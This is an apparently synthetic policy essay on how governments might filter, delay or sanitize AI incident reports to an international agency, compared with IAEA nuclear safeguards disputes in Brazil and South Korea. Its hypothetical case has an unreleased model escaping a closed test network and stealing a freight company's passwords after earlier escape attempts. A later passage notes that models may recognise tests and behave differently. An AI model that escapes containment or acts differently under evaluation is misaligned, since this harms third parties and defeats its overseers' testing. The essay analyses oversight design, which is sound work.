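# How governments may shield their AI companies from international reporting demands

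## How governments come between AI developers and an international agency

An international agency for artificial intelligence would learn of most dangerous events indirectly. The developer, the company that trains and releases a model, holds the first record of what the model did. Under the usual treaty design, the developer's home state, the country whose law governs it, reports to the international body. The agency would therefore usually learn of an event only if the developer decided to tell its government and the government decided to pass the report on.

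Governments have reasons to do a poor job of passing information about their AI developers to an international agency. Some developers are national champions, companies that a government favours because it treats their success as a national interest. A damaging report about such a company is also awkward for the government that holds it. No international agency with inspection powers over AI exists as of December 2026, so the nearest evidence of how governments would behave towards one comes from older arrangements for weapons, trade and company audits.

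### Why treaty bodies deal with states

A treaty binds the governments that sign it, and companies are not signatories. An international body has no police or courts to make a company hand over its records. Only the government of the territory where the company operates can do that or admit foreign inspectors.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews five security agreements, all of them between states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 178 member states when the paper was written. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 governments. The board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, but any sanctions the Council orders take effect only as each member state carries them out. Governments also acted as intermediaries in inspections under the arms treaties between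 Washington and Moscow. For example, an American government body escorted Russian inspectors around American facilities. Governments could also stop inspections, as Russia did in August 2022, six months before it suspended its participation in the New START treaty.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, applies this design to AI. Developers would notify their own government before a large training run, describe their security, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. An international agency would then harmonize and monitor the national regimes. Belfield finds the nuclear comparison attractive because advanced AI needs scarce chips and huge, visible buildings, and because regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies.

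That argument works for data centres but much less well for incidents. An inspector can weigh uranium months after a government declared it, but the only record of what a model did on one afternoon may be in the developer's own logs. An agency checking an incident report would therefore have less evidence to compare it with than the IAEA usually has.

### One incident, from day 0 to day 60

In an invented case, a developer is testing an unreleased model on hacking exercises inside a closed network. The model finds a faulty connection, leaves the network and enters a freight company's computer system, where it copies passwords for nine hours before an engineer notices and stops the test on day 0. The developer's logs show that the model had tried and failed to leave the network in two earlier tests.

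On day 5 the developer sends its government a full report of the break-in and two short reports on the earlier attempts. Officials consult the trade ministry and the intelligence service. The developer releases the model on day 45, and the international agency receives a one-paragraph report on day 60.

| What the developer recorded | What the agency reads on day 60 |
|---|---|
| The model left a closed network through a faulty connection and entered a freight company's system | During a security test, a model reached an outside system |
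| It copied passwords for nine hours before anyone noticed | The developer stopped the test |
| It had tried to leave the network in two earlier tests | Nothing |
| The developer planned to release it on day 45 | Nothing |

The government filtered out the two earlier attempts by withholding whole reports, or a whole category of them. Officials may not have intended to conceal anything and may simply have classed failed attempts as test results. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm" to people, property or the environment, which probably covers both attempts. A government that counted only actual harm would filter out every near miss without ever having to make a decision about a particular company.

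Delaying means passing a report on too late for the recipient to act on it, so whether sixty days is too long depends on when the model is released. Here the model had already been on the market for fifteen days when the agency received the report. If the developer had planned its release for day 90, the agency would have had a month to question the home state or warn other governments.

The paragraph is an example of sanitizing, which means passing on a report with important content removed or reworded. The agency could probably do without the freight company's identity, and perhaps without the exact fault in the network, so cutting those details may not count as sanitizing. Cutting the nine hours it took the developer to notice the break-in does count, because a developer that takes that long has a different problem from one that takes a minute.

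Some of these practices would be much easier for an agency to notice than others. It can spot a delay if the report includes the date of the event. It can detect sanitizing if it obtains another account, for instance from the freight company, which knows that somebody copied its passwords. The freight company would then be a second channel, a way for the agency to learn the facts without the home state's consent. Filtering is the hardest to notice, because a country that withholds every report looks the same to the agency as a country where nothing happened.

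### Where the information stopped

If a newspaper revealed the two earlier attempts a year later, the home state might not be guilty of a cover-up, though it would be natural to accuse it of one.

A developer may never have told its government about a safety incident or dangerous capability. This could happen in the United States, where no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report either, although some states have passed such laws, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, published by the Slovenian newspaper Delo in November 2026. The accord that leading American companies signed at the White House in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadline. In Britain, a House of Commons letter published by UK Parliament asked ministers what reporting requirements covered events like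 the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and whether ministers thought those requirements adequate.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists Chinese rules that require providers of generative AI to promptly inform the authorities when they find illegal content or misuse of a model. A break-in by an unreleased model during a test may not count as either, though China's separate cybersecurity rules, which the institute did not list, might cover it. Even if a developer reports an incident, the right officials may not understand the report. Delo describes Chinese oversight as spread across several agencies, some of them short of technical capacity, while many of the leading experts work in private institutes that have no power to demand a developer's internal logs.

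Alternatively, the government knew and withheld the information. The clearest precedent in the review by Wasil and colleagues is the Soviet Union, which secretly developed biological weapons while it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention had no inspectors and relied on what states chose to disclose, and defectors revealed the programme. Similarly, an opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspections followed. Both governments were hiding their own programmes, not a private company's, so they had a stronger motive than a government shielding a developer. But both cases show the weakness of a system that relies on reports from the party with something to hide.

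An agency might also receive the information and not act on it. The IAEA cannot impose penalties; it informs its board, the Security Council and its members. Some bodies can make decisions only by consensus. Russia has been accused of blocking, on its own, updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use technology. If an AI agency had the same rule, a home state could veto any response to its own report.

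These failures need different remedies. A domestic law with penalties helps when developers don't report, but not when their government withholds the reports from the agency. A second reporting channel helps with a government that does this. Neither remedy helps much if the agency's own members prevent it from acting.

Measures to improve reporting can also work against each other. To encourage developers to report, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, proposed an American reporting hub that would offer confidentiality and guarantee that only government agencies could see sensitive details of their systems. This seems sensible, but depending on how officials interpret the guarantee, it could stop them from sending those details to an international agency. A government that wanted to protect a developer could cite the guarantee in good or bad faith.

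### Why a government might hold a report back

The most familiar reason for governments to shield their AI developers is to protect them commercially. A developer can lose customers over an incident report, and competitors can learn from it how the developer builds and tests its models. Governments have accepted this argument in weapons control, where the stakes were at least as high. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention over concerns about proprietary information. Brazil cited industrial secrets when it hid parts of its uranium enrichment plant from nuclear inspectors.

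A government may care more about the country's position than about the company. Rival states can learn how capable an unreleased model is from a report that it broke out of a closed network, possibly months before anyone can buy it. Donald Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top economic and security priority, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. An administration with that priority would have reason to keep such a report within the country even if the developer were willing to publish it.

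The remaining motive is to keep dangerous details from spreading, a concern the agency ought to share. If the report explains precisely how the model got into the freight company's system, every official who reads it, in every member state, will have instructions for doing the same. Withholding that passage until the company has repaired its system is ordinary good practice in computer security.

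The same deletion can serve all of these purposes. The passage on how the model escaped embarrasses the developer, reveals the model's abilities and could help an attacker. A government that cuts it will cite security, the most respectable of the three reasons, and outsiders can't check that claim without reading the passage. Within the government, the trade ministry may want the cut to protect sales and the intelligence service may want it to protect secrets, but the agency sees only the edited paragraph and a single explanation.

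An agency could still learn something from cuts that the government's stated reason does not explain. The length of a break-in and the number of earlier attempts are useless to an attacker, so a government that removes them "for security" is probably protecting something else. It is harder to tell whether it is protecting the company or the country's lead in AI, and if the developer is a national champion, the government may not distinguish between the two. A single report will seldom settle the question, but comparing many would help, especially if the government edited reports on its favoured developer more heavily than reports on other companies.

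### The position in December 2026

International cooperation so far is between national bodies. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of institutes that share methods for testing models. The institutes come from nine countries, including the United States and Britain, and the European Union. China is not a member. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to open a channel between their governments for reporting AI incidents, but Delo points out that neither government's leading developers currently give it the information it would need to send.

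There are many proposals for something stronger. Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog* reported that OpenAI called in June for an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown of AI development. The National University of Singapore essay *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* argues for an agency that would support common standards for incident reporting and provide a trusted forum for sharing information about risks. In September, 22 political leaders asked governments to set up systems for sharing reports of serious incidents and to explore a new institution under the United Nations. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because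 those two governments would have to relay many of the reports.

Britain has since proposed its own plan. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the summit he will host on 27 and 28 November 2027. His office, 10 Downing Street, set out four guardrails for it in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Governments and the public should hear about the risks, with developers "quick to report incidents". Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The technology should also benefit the public.

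The statement does not specify who would receive a developer's incident report, when it would be due, or whether one government would pass it to another or to an international body. The wording would fit a system in which developers report to their home state, report to several governments at once, or simply publish their reports. Only the first would let the home state filter, delay or sanitize a report before anyone else saw it. The statement does mention a 24-hour deadline, but that deadline comes from a British cybersecurity bill on serious attacks against essential services, data centres and IT providers, and does not require AI developers to report what their models do.

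It is also unclear how binding the compact would be. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* described the second guardrail as "requiring" developers to report incidents. 10 Downing Street did not call it a requirement and wrote that Burnham had asked companies to be transparent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a national body that tests advanced models by voluntary agreement with developers, is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. AISI wrote in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Downing Street has offered AISI's help with independent evaluation, which raises the same problem because a government has a say in what happens to the findings of an evaluator that belongs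 to it.

The politics of the G20 favour a modest reporting compact over a new international agency. In September its members, including Britain, endorsed a set of American guidelines called the Carolina Principles. According to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, the principles are non-binding and urge governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. Leaders were due to adopt them formally at the December summit. A compact under which developers report to existing national authorities could fit these principles fairly easily, but a new agency with its own inspectors could not.

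## Brazil's enrichment plant and the protection of industrial secrets from nuclear inspectors

The IAEA has collected sensitive industrial information through governments since the 1970s, under rules that some of those governments shaped to protect their own nuclear industries. Brazil and the IAEA clashed over those rules in 2004, when Brazil hid the machines in its new enrichment plant from inspectors. They were able to settle because the IAEA learns much of what it needs by measuring uranium, but an international AI agency would have far less to measure.

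### How nuclear information reaches the IAEA

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on all their civil nuclear material. Each state signs its own agreement with the IAEA, based on the agency's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153 after its document number.

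A company that runs a plant records every delivery, shipment and loss of uranium or plutonium and reports the figures to a national accounting office. The government then sends the IAEA a declaration, a formal statement to an international body about activities under the government's jurisdiction. Declarations about changes in stock are due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened. If the government believes that more than an agreed amount of material may have gone missing, it must send a special report "without delay".

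Inspectors check these declared figures against the plant's own records, weigh containers, take samples, and put seals and cameras on stores. For each part of a plant, they calculate the "material unaccounted for", the difference between the amount on the books and the amount physically there. Both the exporting and the importing government must also notify the agency of larger shipments, so if a government left out an import, its reports would conflict with the exporter's.

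INFCIRC/153 also allows the agency to require "only the minimum amount of information and data" it needs for its job. If a government considers a design particularly sensitive, inspectors must be willing to study the drawings on the government's premises and leave without a copy. The government can ask for a separate accounting boundary around a production step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves the step without watching it. The agency must protect any secrets its staff learn, and it may share details only with its board and with employees who need them. Specialists now call this approach managed access, which means arranging an inspection so that inspectors can check a claim without seeing protected secrets.

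On routine visits, inspectors may go only to "strategic points", locations agreed in advance where the measurements together are enough to account for the material. Inspection time is also capped, and for a large plant that enriches uranium to no more than 5%, the cap starts at 100 inspector-days a year and rises with the amount of material. If the IAEA thinks it has too little information, it can request a special inspection, but it needs the government's agreement to visit additional locations. If they disagree, the question can go to the IAEA's board, which can call on the government to act at once if the need is urgent.

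### What West Germany and Japan feared

Governments with growing nuclear industries pressed for these limits, West Germany especially hard. Küntzel (2014), in *Bonn und die Bombe*, reconstructed the negotiations from government papers and interviews with participants. West German officials expected inspections to interrupt production and add costs that American, British and French competitors would escape, because the NPT required no inspections in states that already had nuclear weapons. Officials at Euratom, the European atomic energy community, whose inspectors already checked West German plants, worried that research and industry might move to France.

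Espionage was another concern. In *Letter from Minister Franz J. Strauss*, the West German finance minister warned the foreign minister, Willy Brandt, that the treaty would let other states monitor scientific research under cover of the IAEA. Strauss opposed the treaty and had reason to exaggerate. A secret cable to Australia's Department of External Affairs (1968) is better evidence, because it records a private conversation in which a German diplomat, Rolf Ramisch, contradicted his ambassador. The ambassador had claimed that industrial espionage was no longer an issue, but Ramisch said German industry still considered it a major concern in making and processing nuclear fuel, where small adjustments to the fuel could be worth a great deal over time. He added that some American companies felt the same.

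West Germany wanted to replace inspectors with instruments. Researchers at Karlsruhe proposed measuring the flow of nuclear material at a few selected points, the origin of the "strategic points" in INFCIRC/153. As Küntzel describes it, the ideal inspector would resemble a man who reads the gas meter without entering the flat, and confidential Foreign Office papers of 1967 mentioned "black boxes" on the chimney. Küntzel, who finished the book in 1992, found that the Karlsruhe programme had still not produced instruments that could do this, and that inspectors had proved impossible to replace. West Germany and Japan therefore concentrated on reducing the inspectors' working time and powers.

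More than 40 states negotiated the template in Vienna over 82 meetings, and the IAEA's board approved it in April 1971. Under the older rules, inspectors could enter the larger plants at any time, but only if the state had placed them under safeguards. West Germany's representative in Vienna, Werner Ungerer, explained that the older system mostly covered countries that received nuclear material or equipment from abroad. The new template covered all the peaceful nuclear material in a country, but in exchange inspectors lost much of their freedom to move within each plant.

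This bargaining also produced the national accounting offices. West Germany wanted the IAEA to accept Euratom's inspections and merely check its methods from time to time. According to a government statement published in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020), West Germany intended to postpone ratifying the NPT while Euratom and the IAEA negotiated over inspections. Japan then demanded the same privileges for a national system of its own. The United States flatly rejected this, but the final text required every state to set up such a system and the IAEA to make full use of it. This also saved the IAEA, which was short of inspectors, a lot of work. Küntzel quotes a British specialist who dismissed the result in 1977 as little more than self-inspection. That seems too harsh, since the IAEA kept the right to make its own measurements, but governments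 did become intermediaries between the plants and the agency.

American records confirm that Bonn influenced the draft treaty. One of them, the Wilson Center's *The President’s Trip to Germany (Chancellor Adenauer's Funeral), April 1967* (1967), details West German suggestions that Washington had already written into the draft. Bonn's motives are harder to establish. Küntzel argues that West German leaders also wanted to keep open the possibility of nuclear weapons, perhaps as part of a European force, and that Euratom's inspectors would have hindered this less than the IAEA's. Küntzel is a severe critic of the policy and could not see the complete Foreign Office files. But even if only some officials thought this way, they could have used commercial secrecy as a respectable reason to ask for lighter inspections.

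### The dispute at Resende

Brazil also claimed secrecy for a plant at Resende, about 100 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro. In 2000 the state-owned company that supplies Brazil's nuclear fuel hired the navy to build an enrichment plant there, using centrifuges the navy had designed. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter atoms needed for fuel from the heavier ones. Each machine separates them only slightly, so engineers connect many with pipes into a group called a cascade.

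Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* attributes the secrecy to the design of the centrifuges' bearings. Brazil maintained that its centrifuges had two magnetic bearings instead of one, and that this gave it a commercial advantage. TerraDaily quoted the Brazilian claim that the machine floated at both ends and that nobody else had managed this. The IAEA wanted a clearer view of the centrifuges to check that no uranium was going to a weapons programme.

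Inspectors who visited in early 2004 found parts of the site and its equipment covered, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*. Brazilian officials replied that they did not have to disclose every detail of the process. In April they kept the inspectors out of much of the plant and let them monitor only the uranium that arrived and left. Brazil also worried about visits at short notice, because its staff might have just two hours to cover the sensitive parts. Permanent panels solved that problem but also prevented inspectors from ever seeing the equipment behind them.

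Brazil's position had some basis. Odair Dias Gonçalves, the head of the country's nuclear energy commission, told TerraDaily that the same panels had stood in front of the centrifuges at the Aramar pilot plant and that inspectors had not objected. In a statement carried by Agência Brasil, the science ministry denied that Brazil was hindering anyone. INFCIRC/153, the usual template for full safeguards, also required the IAEA to ask for as little as possible.

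The Carnegie Endowment (2004), however, pointed out that the IAEA was already inspecting ten other centrifuge plants, whose owners presumably had secrets too. Some critics doubted that the bearings were worth hiding, saying that Urenco, a European enrichment company, had tried a similar design and abandoned it as inefficient. Squassoni and Fite also reported persistent rumours that the panels concealed a foreign design which Brazil had obtained covertly. If the rumours were true, Brazil was hiding the machine's origin, and outsiders could not distinguish this from hiding an invention.

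The standoff began to ease in October. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) reported that three IAEA experts accepted Brazil's restrictions for a one-day visit, to judge whether they could still do their work. Brazil showed them the pipes and valves and kept the other components behind panels. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reported that the IAEA had accepted an inspection arrangement by January 2005. Squassoni and Fite describe it as a compromise. Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first of four planned modules, but it had to redesign the casings for the later ones. The IAEA would add seals and surveillance where uranium gas entered and left the cascades.

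A regional body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), also had inspectors at Resende. Brazil and Argentina created it in 1991, after both had pursued secret nuclear work as military rivals. Its inspectors from each country check the other's plants. Under an agreement among Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA, both agencies apply safeguards at every civil nuclear site in the two countries. At Resende, the IAEA worked alongside ABACC but still had to reach its own conclusions from its own measurements. The founders had modelled ABACC on Euratom, and the old argument about duplicate inspections arose again.

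ABACC is a promising kind of second channel because an Argentine inspector has a national reason to look hard at a Brazilian plant. But the two governments also shared interests. Neither had signed the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that widens what states must declare, and Argentina also opposed proposals to stop more countries from enriching uranium. A regional body made up of rivals can help expose cheating by one of them, but it is less likely to help when both want the international agency to see less.

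### Weighing the uranium instead of looking at the machine

The compromise was possible because nobody needs to see a centrifuge to check what it produces. Natural uranium contains about 0.711% uranium-235, the lighter kind that most reactors need in a higher concentration. Suppose that a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium and enriches it to 4%. The leftover uranium, known as tails, still contains 0.3%. The product and the tails must together weigh as much as the feed, and they must together contain as much uranium-235. If P is the weight of the product in kilograms, then:

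1,000 × 0.711% = P × 4% + (1,000 − P) × 0.3%

The solution is P = 1,000 × (0.711 − 0.3) ÷ (4 − 0.3), which is about 111 kg. The remaining 889 kg must be tails.

| | Uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Weight of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 1,000 kg | 0.711% | 7.11 kg |
| Product | 111 kg | 4% | 4.44 kg |
| Tails | 889 kg | 0.3% | 2.67 kg |

An inspector can do this sum with scales and a few samples, and the answer doesn't depend on how many magnetic bearings the machine has. The inspector can also use it to detect some fairly clever thefts. Suppose the operator steals 11 kg of the product and adds 11 kg of old tails to the waste to make up the weight. The total is still 1,000 kg, but 100 kg of product and 900 kg of tails contain only 6.70 kg of uranium-235, so 0.41 kg is missing.

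Real measurements are less exact, so small thefts could go unnoticed. Ramisch estimated that the IAEA's system in 1968 had an uncertainty of 1% to 2%. He calculated that this share of the plutonium expected in 1980 would be enough for several hundred weapons, although according to the Australian cable, most of it would be unsuitable for weapons. Even a tiny percentage error can amount to a lot of material across a whole industry, but it matters less at a single small plant.

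### Undeclared feed and hidden pipes

A more serious weakness is that the sum includes only the uranium that someone weighs. If the operator brings in a second 1,000 kg through a hidden pipe and takes the product and tails out the same way, the declared figures still balance, and the operator has 111 kg of undeclared enriched uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* raised this objection to the panels at Resende. Brazil argued that inspectors would see everything that entered or left the plant, but with the panels in the way they could hardly be sure that the centrifuges had no second supply.

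The machines would have to do twice as much work to process the second load, so an inspector who knew the plant's true capacity might notice that the declared production used only half of it. Squassoni and Fite mention critics who warned that the IAEA did not measure how much individual centrifuges could separate. Without that measurement, an operator could understate the plant's capacity and use the undeclared portion to enrich undeclared uranium. Brazil's secrecy kept outsiders from knowing how efficient its machines were. The panels may therefore have hidden information that would interest a competitor and an inspector equally, which would make commercial secrets harder to separate from safeguards information than Brazil implied.

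Giving inspectors access to the pipes and valves was a sensible response to the risk of a second, hidden supply of feed, because such a supply would need a connection that inspectors might find by following the pipework. Published accounts do not describe what the panels covered in enough detail to establish how much of the pipework inspectors could follow. The additional seals and surveillance would have helped at the declared entry and exit points, but not with a pipe elsewhere. IAEA officials were reportedly confident that the arrangement was adequate. In 2005, Squassoni and Fite saw no evidence that Brazil was reconsidering its commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons.

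Undeclared plants are a bigger problem than undeclared pipes. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the IAEA's original system repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities because its designers had concentrated on declared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Every secret programme the system missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon, but that was partly luck. To find undeclared sites, the IAEA relies heavily on tips from other governments' intelligence agencies.

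### Why an AI agency could not do the same sum

Evidence about an AI model's safety has no material balance, so the agency has no total to compare with what it receives. If a developer runs 1,000 safety tests and gives its government the results of 900, nothing in those results shows that another 100 exist. Staff can also copy, edit or delete a log without changing anything an inspector could weigh.

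Parts of INFCIRC/153 would still be useful. An agency's staff could read a developer's incident logs at the developer's offices and leave without copies, as IAEA inspectors can with sensitive drawings. This would ease much of the fear of leaks. But the staff could not tell from the logs alone whether they were complete, whereas inspectors at Resende could compare the drawings with the building itself.

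Tests of AI models are also less dependable than uranium samples. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, separates trade secrets, a problem that disclosure can solve, from cases in which a model recognizes a test and behaves differently. In Rost's view, even full access to the model and its training records does not solve the second problem. The Resende dispute was about a trade secret, and inspectors could have seen what was behind the panels if Brazil had removed them. An AI agency could get full access and still not know how a model would behave outside the test. Rost offers this pattern as a hypothesis drawn from six cases rated by one person, so it needs more testing.

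Advocates of AI inspections reply, with good reason, that inspectors can measure computing power by counting chips. In a hypothetical example, a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 900,000 chip-days over a 90-day quarter. The developer declares 500,000 chip-days for training a new model, 300,000 for serving customers and 60,000 for maintenance and idle time. The other 40,000 need an explanation, much as missing uranium would.

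Baker suggests that mechanisms built into the chips could help inspectors check such declarations without exposing the developer's data or software, if researchers first develop secure, affordable methods. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the chips were where the owner claimed and that nobody had tampered with them. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be similar to what states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or lower. Nearly all states have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, so it would not be unreasonable to ask them to disclose data centres.

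Chip accounting would have the same weakness as uranium accounting, because chips in an undeclared building would not be counted. Ordinary commercial chips could also offer a way around it if they became good enough for the work. Unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed for a given capability can fall as training methods improve, so a reporting threshold that makes sense one year may miss dangerous models a few years later.

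Incident reports pose a more basic difficulty because a meter measures how much computing a developer did, while the agency needs to know what the model did with it. In the hypothetical case of the model that broke into a freight company, the test would have used a tiny share of the developer's chips for part of a day. The home state could declare every chip-day accurately and still withhold the report of the break-in.

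## South Korea's undeclared nuclear experiments

The IAEA knew about Brazil's enrichment plant and argued over how much of it inspectors could see, but South Korea left whole experiments out of its reports to the agency, some of them for more than twenty years. When Seoul admitted to them in 2004, it said scientists at a state laboratory had done the work without the government's knowledge. Either the laboratory never told the government, or the government knew and kept the information from the IAEA.

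### What the scientists did

The scientists worked for the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a government laboratory. The fullest account of the case is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), a report to the agency's board by its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei.

The most recent experiments, in early 2000, used lasers to enrich uranium. The lasers acted on the lighter uranium-235 atoms in uranium vapour so that a plate could collect them separately. KAERI's scientists started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium and produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. It averaged 10.2% uranium-235 and peaked at 77%, a level theoretically high enough for a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Seoul's Nuclear Sins in Past*. The product contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a thousandth of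 the roughly 25 grams in the original metal. This was far too little for a bomb, but the experiments showed that the method worked.

The plutonium experiment was much older. In 1981 KAERI put a small fuel assembly into a research reactor in Seoul for 82 days. The assembly contained 2.5 kg of depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium, and a little of the uranium turned into plutonium in the reactor. In April and May 1982 the scientists dissolved the assembly and tried to separate the plutonium. The IAEA's report gives 0.7 grams as the amount of plutonium produced in the fuel, though the Arms Control Association described it as the amount separated. South Korea estimated that the solution from the experiment held less than 40 milligrams of plutonium.

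| Undeclared work | Date | Amount | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 g of uranium powder; a tiny product at 0.72% uranium-235 | It asked Seoul about published information |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | About 0.7 g of plutonium in the fuel | Its inspectors found particles in 1997 |
| Conversion to uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg of natural uranium metal | South Korea told inspectors during visits in 2004 |
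| Laser enrichment | January–May 2000 | 200 mg, averaging 10.2% and peaking at 77% | South Korea declared it in August 2004 |

The conversion work supplied the metal for the laser experiments, so both the metal and the material produced from it were missing from the accounts. Inspectors verified 133 kg of metal still in storage, but they could not confirm how much the laboratories had made because South Korea had dismantled them in 1994.

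In the plutonium case, the accounts also contained false entries. At the end of May 1982, South Korea's inventory placed the fuel assembly in the reactor core, although KAERI had already dissolved it. In September 1983, the government reported the assembly as discarded fuel that had never been irradiated. The IAEA therefore had a report on the assembly that was wrong about the important fact, its irradiation. This had the same effect as sanitizing the report, whether or not anyone intended it.

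### How the experiments came to light

South Korea signed the Additional Protocol in June 1999, and it came into force there on 19 February 2004. KAERI enriched uranium with lasers about seven months after the signature and four years before the protocol's wider reporting duties applied.

The older safeguards agreement mainly covers nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. The protocol adds nuclear-related activities and the manufacture of certain equipment, so a state must declare research on enrichment lasers even if the research uses no uranium. Kerr explains in *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program* that the protocol also gives the IAEA more authority to investigate undeclared sites. Inspectors can wipe surfaces there and have a laboratory look for particles, which may remain long after scientists have put away their equipment.

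The IAEA had asked to visit the laser laboratory on 10 December 2002 and again on 1 April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. A South Korean embassy official told Kerr that the government had no obligation to allow such inspections before it ratified the protocol. The IAEA had itself described the visits as a transparency measure, so Seoul was probably within its rights to refuse. Inspectors entered the laboratory in March 2004, but South Korea would not let them take samples until it had submitted its first declaration under the protocol. It also still maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material, but on 23 August it told the IAEA that the programme had used some.

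KAERI seems to have changed its answer because inspectors might take samples. According to *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (Kang, Suzuki and Hayes, 2004), it admitted the experiments to the science ministry only in late June 2004, because it feared that inspectors would find traces of uranium. The ministry then had to include the experiments in a declaration due 180 days after the protocol came into force. Kang and colleagues date the disclosure to 17 August, the day that period ended, while the IAEA gives a later date.

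South Korea took longer to disclose its plutonium experiment, although the IAEA already had physical evidence. Inspectors' samples from the Seoul site contained two suspicious particles in November 1997. This kind of sampling was still fairly new, so the agency was cautious and waited two years before raising the result with South Korea, which did not admit to separating any plutonium. Further samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment on 31 March 2004, more than six years after the first discovery.

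KAERI had allowed that sampling, although Kang and colleagues think it had no duty to. An institute determined to hide the plutonium would probably have refused, unless it assumed that nothing detectable remained after fifteen years.

### Whether the government knew

Seoul's claim of ignorance was plausible. Kang and colleagues concluded that senior policymakers had not supported the laser experiments and that making weapons material would have required much larger equipment. Gary Samore, a non-proliferation specialist, told VOA that the work looked like scientific curiosity. South Korea told the IAEA that only KAERI's president had authorized the experiments.

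The small scale of the experiments is good evidence that South Korea was not building a bomb, but much weaker evidence about who knew of them. A laboratory can easily hide a small experiment from a ministry, and a ministry that hears of one can easily leave it out of a report.

A diplomatic source in Vienna told the Arms Control Association that higher-level officials had probably known about the experiments. The source pointed to the involvement of 14 government scientists, the expensive equipment and earlier attempts to deceive the agency. South Korea had also run a secret weapons programme from 1974 to 1976, which it ended under American pressure. In 1978 the CIA noted laser purchases that suggested a limited programme for separating isotopes, though it had no evidence of experiments with uranium. This evidence is suggestive, but the source was anonymous, and the authoritarian government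 that ran the weapons programme was long gone by 2000.

It is harder to believe that the government knew nothing about the plutonium. The IAEA raised the matter in December 1999, which gave someone in Seoul a reason to question KAERI. Kang and colleagues thought the ministry had not known until 2003, but Kerr cites a newspaper report in which the ministry said the government had reported the experiments to the IAEA in 1983, in a document that contained an error. Officials could have forwarded KAERI's paperwork without understanding it, but that would mean the ministry did little checking.

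KAERI's president, Chang In-soon, told the Washington Post on 8 September that none of the uranium was enriched much above the average of about 10%, although the government had given the IAEA a figure of 77% two weeks earlier. Chang may have been misinformed or may have wanted to calm the public, and outsiders could not tell which.

The rest of the record is just as ambiguous:

| What the IAEA could see | If the government did not know | If the government knew |
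|---|---|---|
| No report of the laser enrichment | KAERI never told the ministry | The ministry withheld the information |
| Two refused visits | Officials trusted KAERI and relied on their legal rights | Officials feared what inspectors would find |
| No operating records for the plutonium work | The scientists kept poor records or lost them | Somebody removed the records |
| A confession in August 2004 | KAERI confessed to the ministry before inspectors could take samples | The government confessed for the same reason |

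Only evidence from inside South Korea could distinguish between these explanations. Inspectors interviewed some of the scientists, but the scientists worked for the government and may have had reason to protect it. A dated letter from KAERI informing the ministry in June 2004 would have supported Seoul's account, though it would not have ruled out an earlier, unrecorded conversation.

Whether the president's office had authorized the experiments mattered less for legal purposes. Wolfsthal (2004) argued in *Seoul Should Not Fear the United Nations Security Council* that South Korea had violated its obligations even if it had not. This is the better rule for an agency that depends on governments, because if ignorance were an excuse, a government would have a reason not to question its own laboratories.

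The rule would be harsher on a government reporting on AI, because most leading AI developers are private. KAERI belonged to the state, so the South Korean ministry could have ordered it to open its files. Without a reporting law, a developer's home state may be unable to demand its logs. That would make the state's claim of ignorance more believable, but the agency would be no better informed.

### A serious concern without a finding

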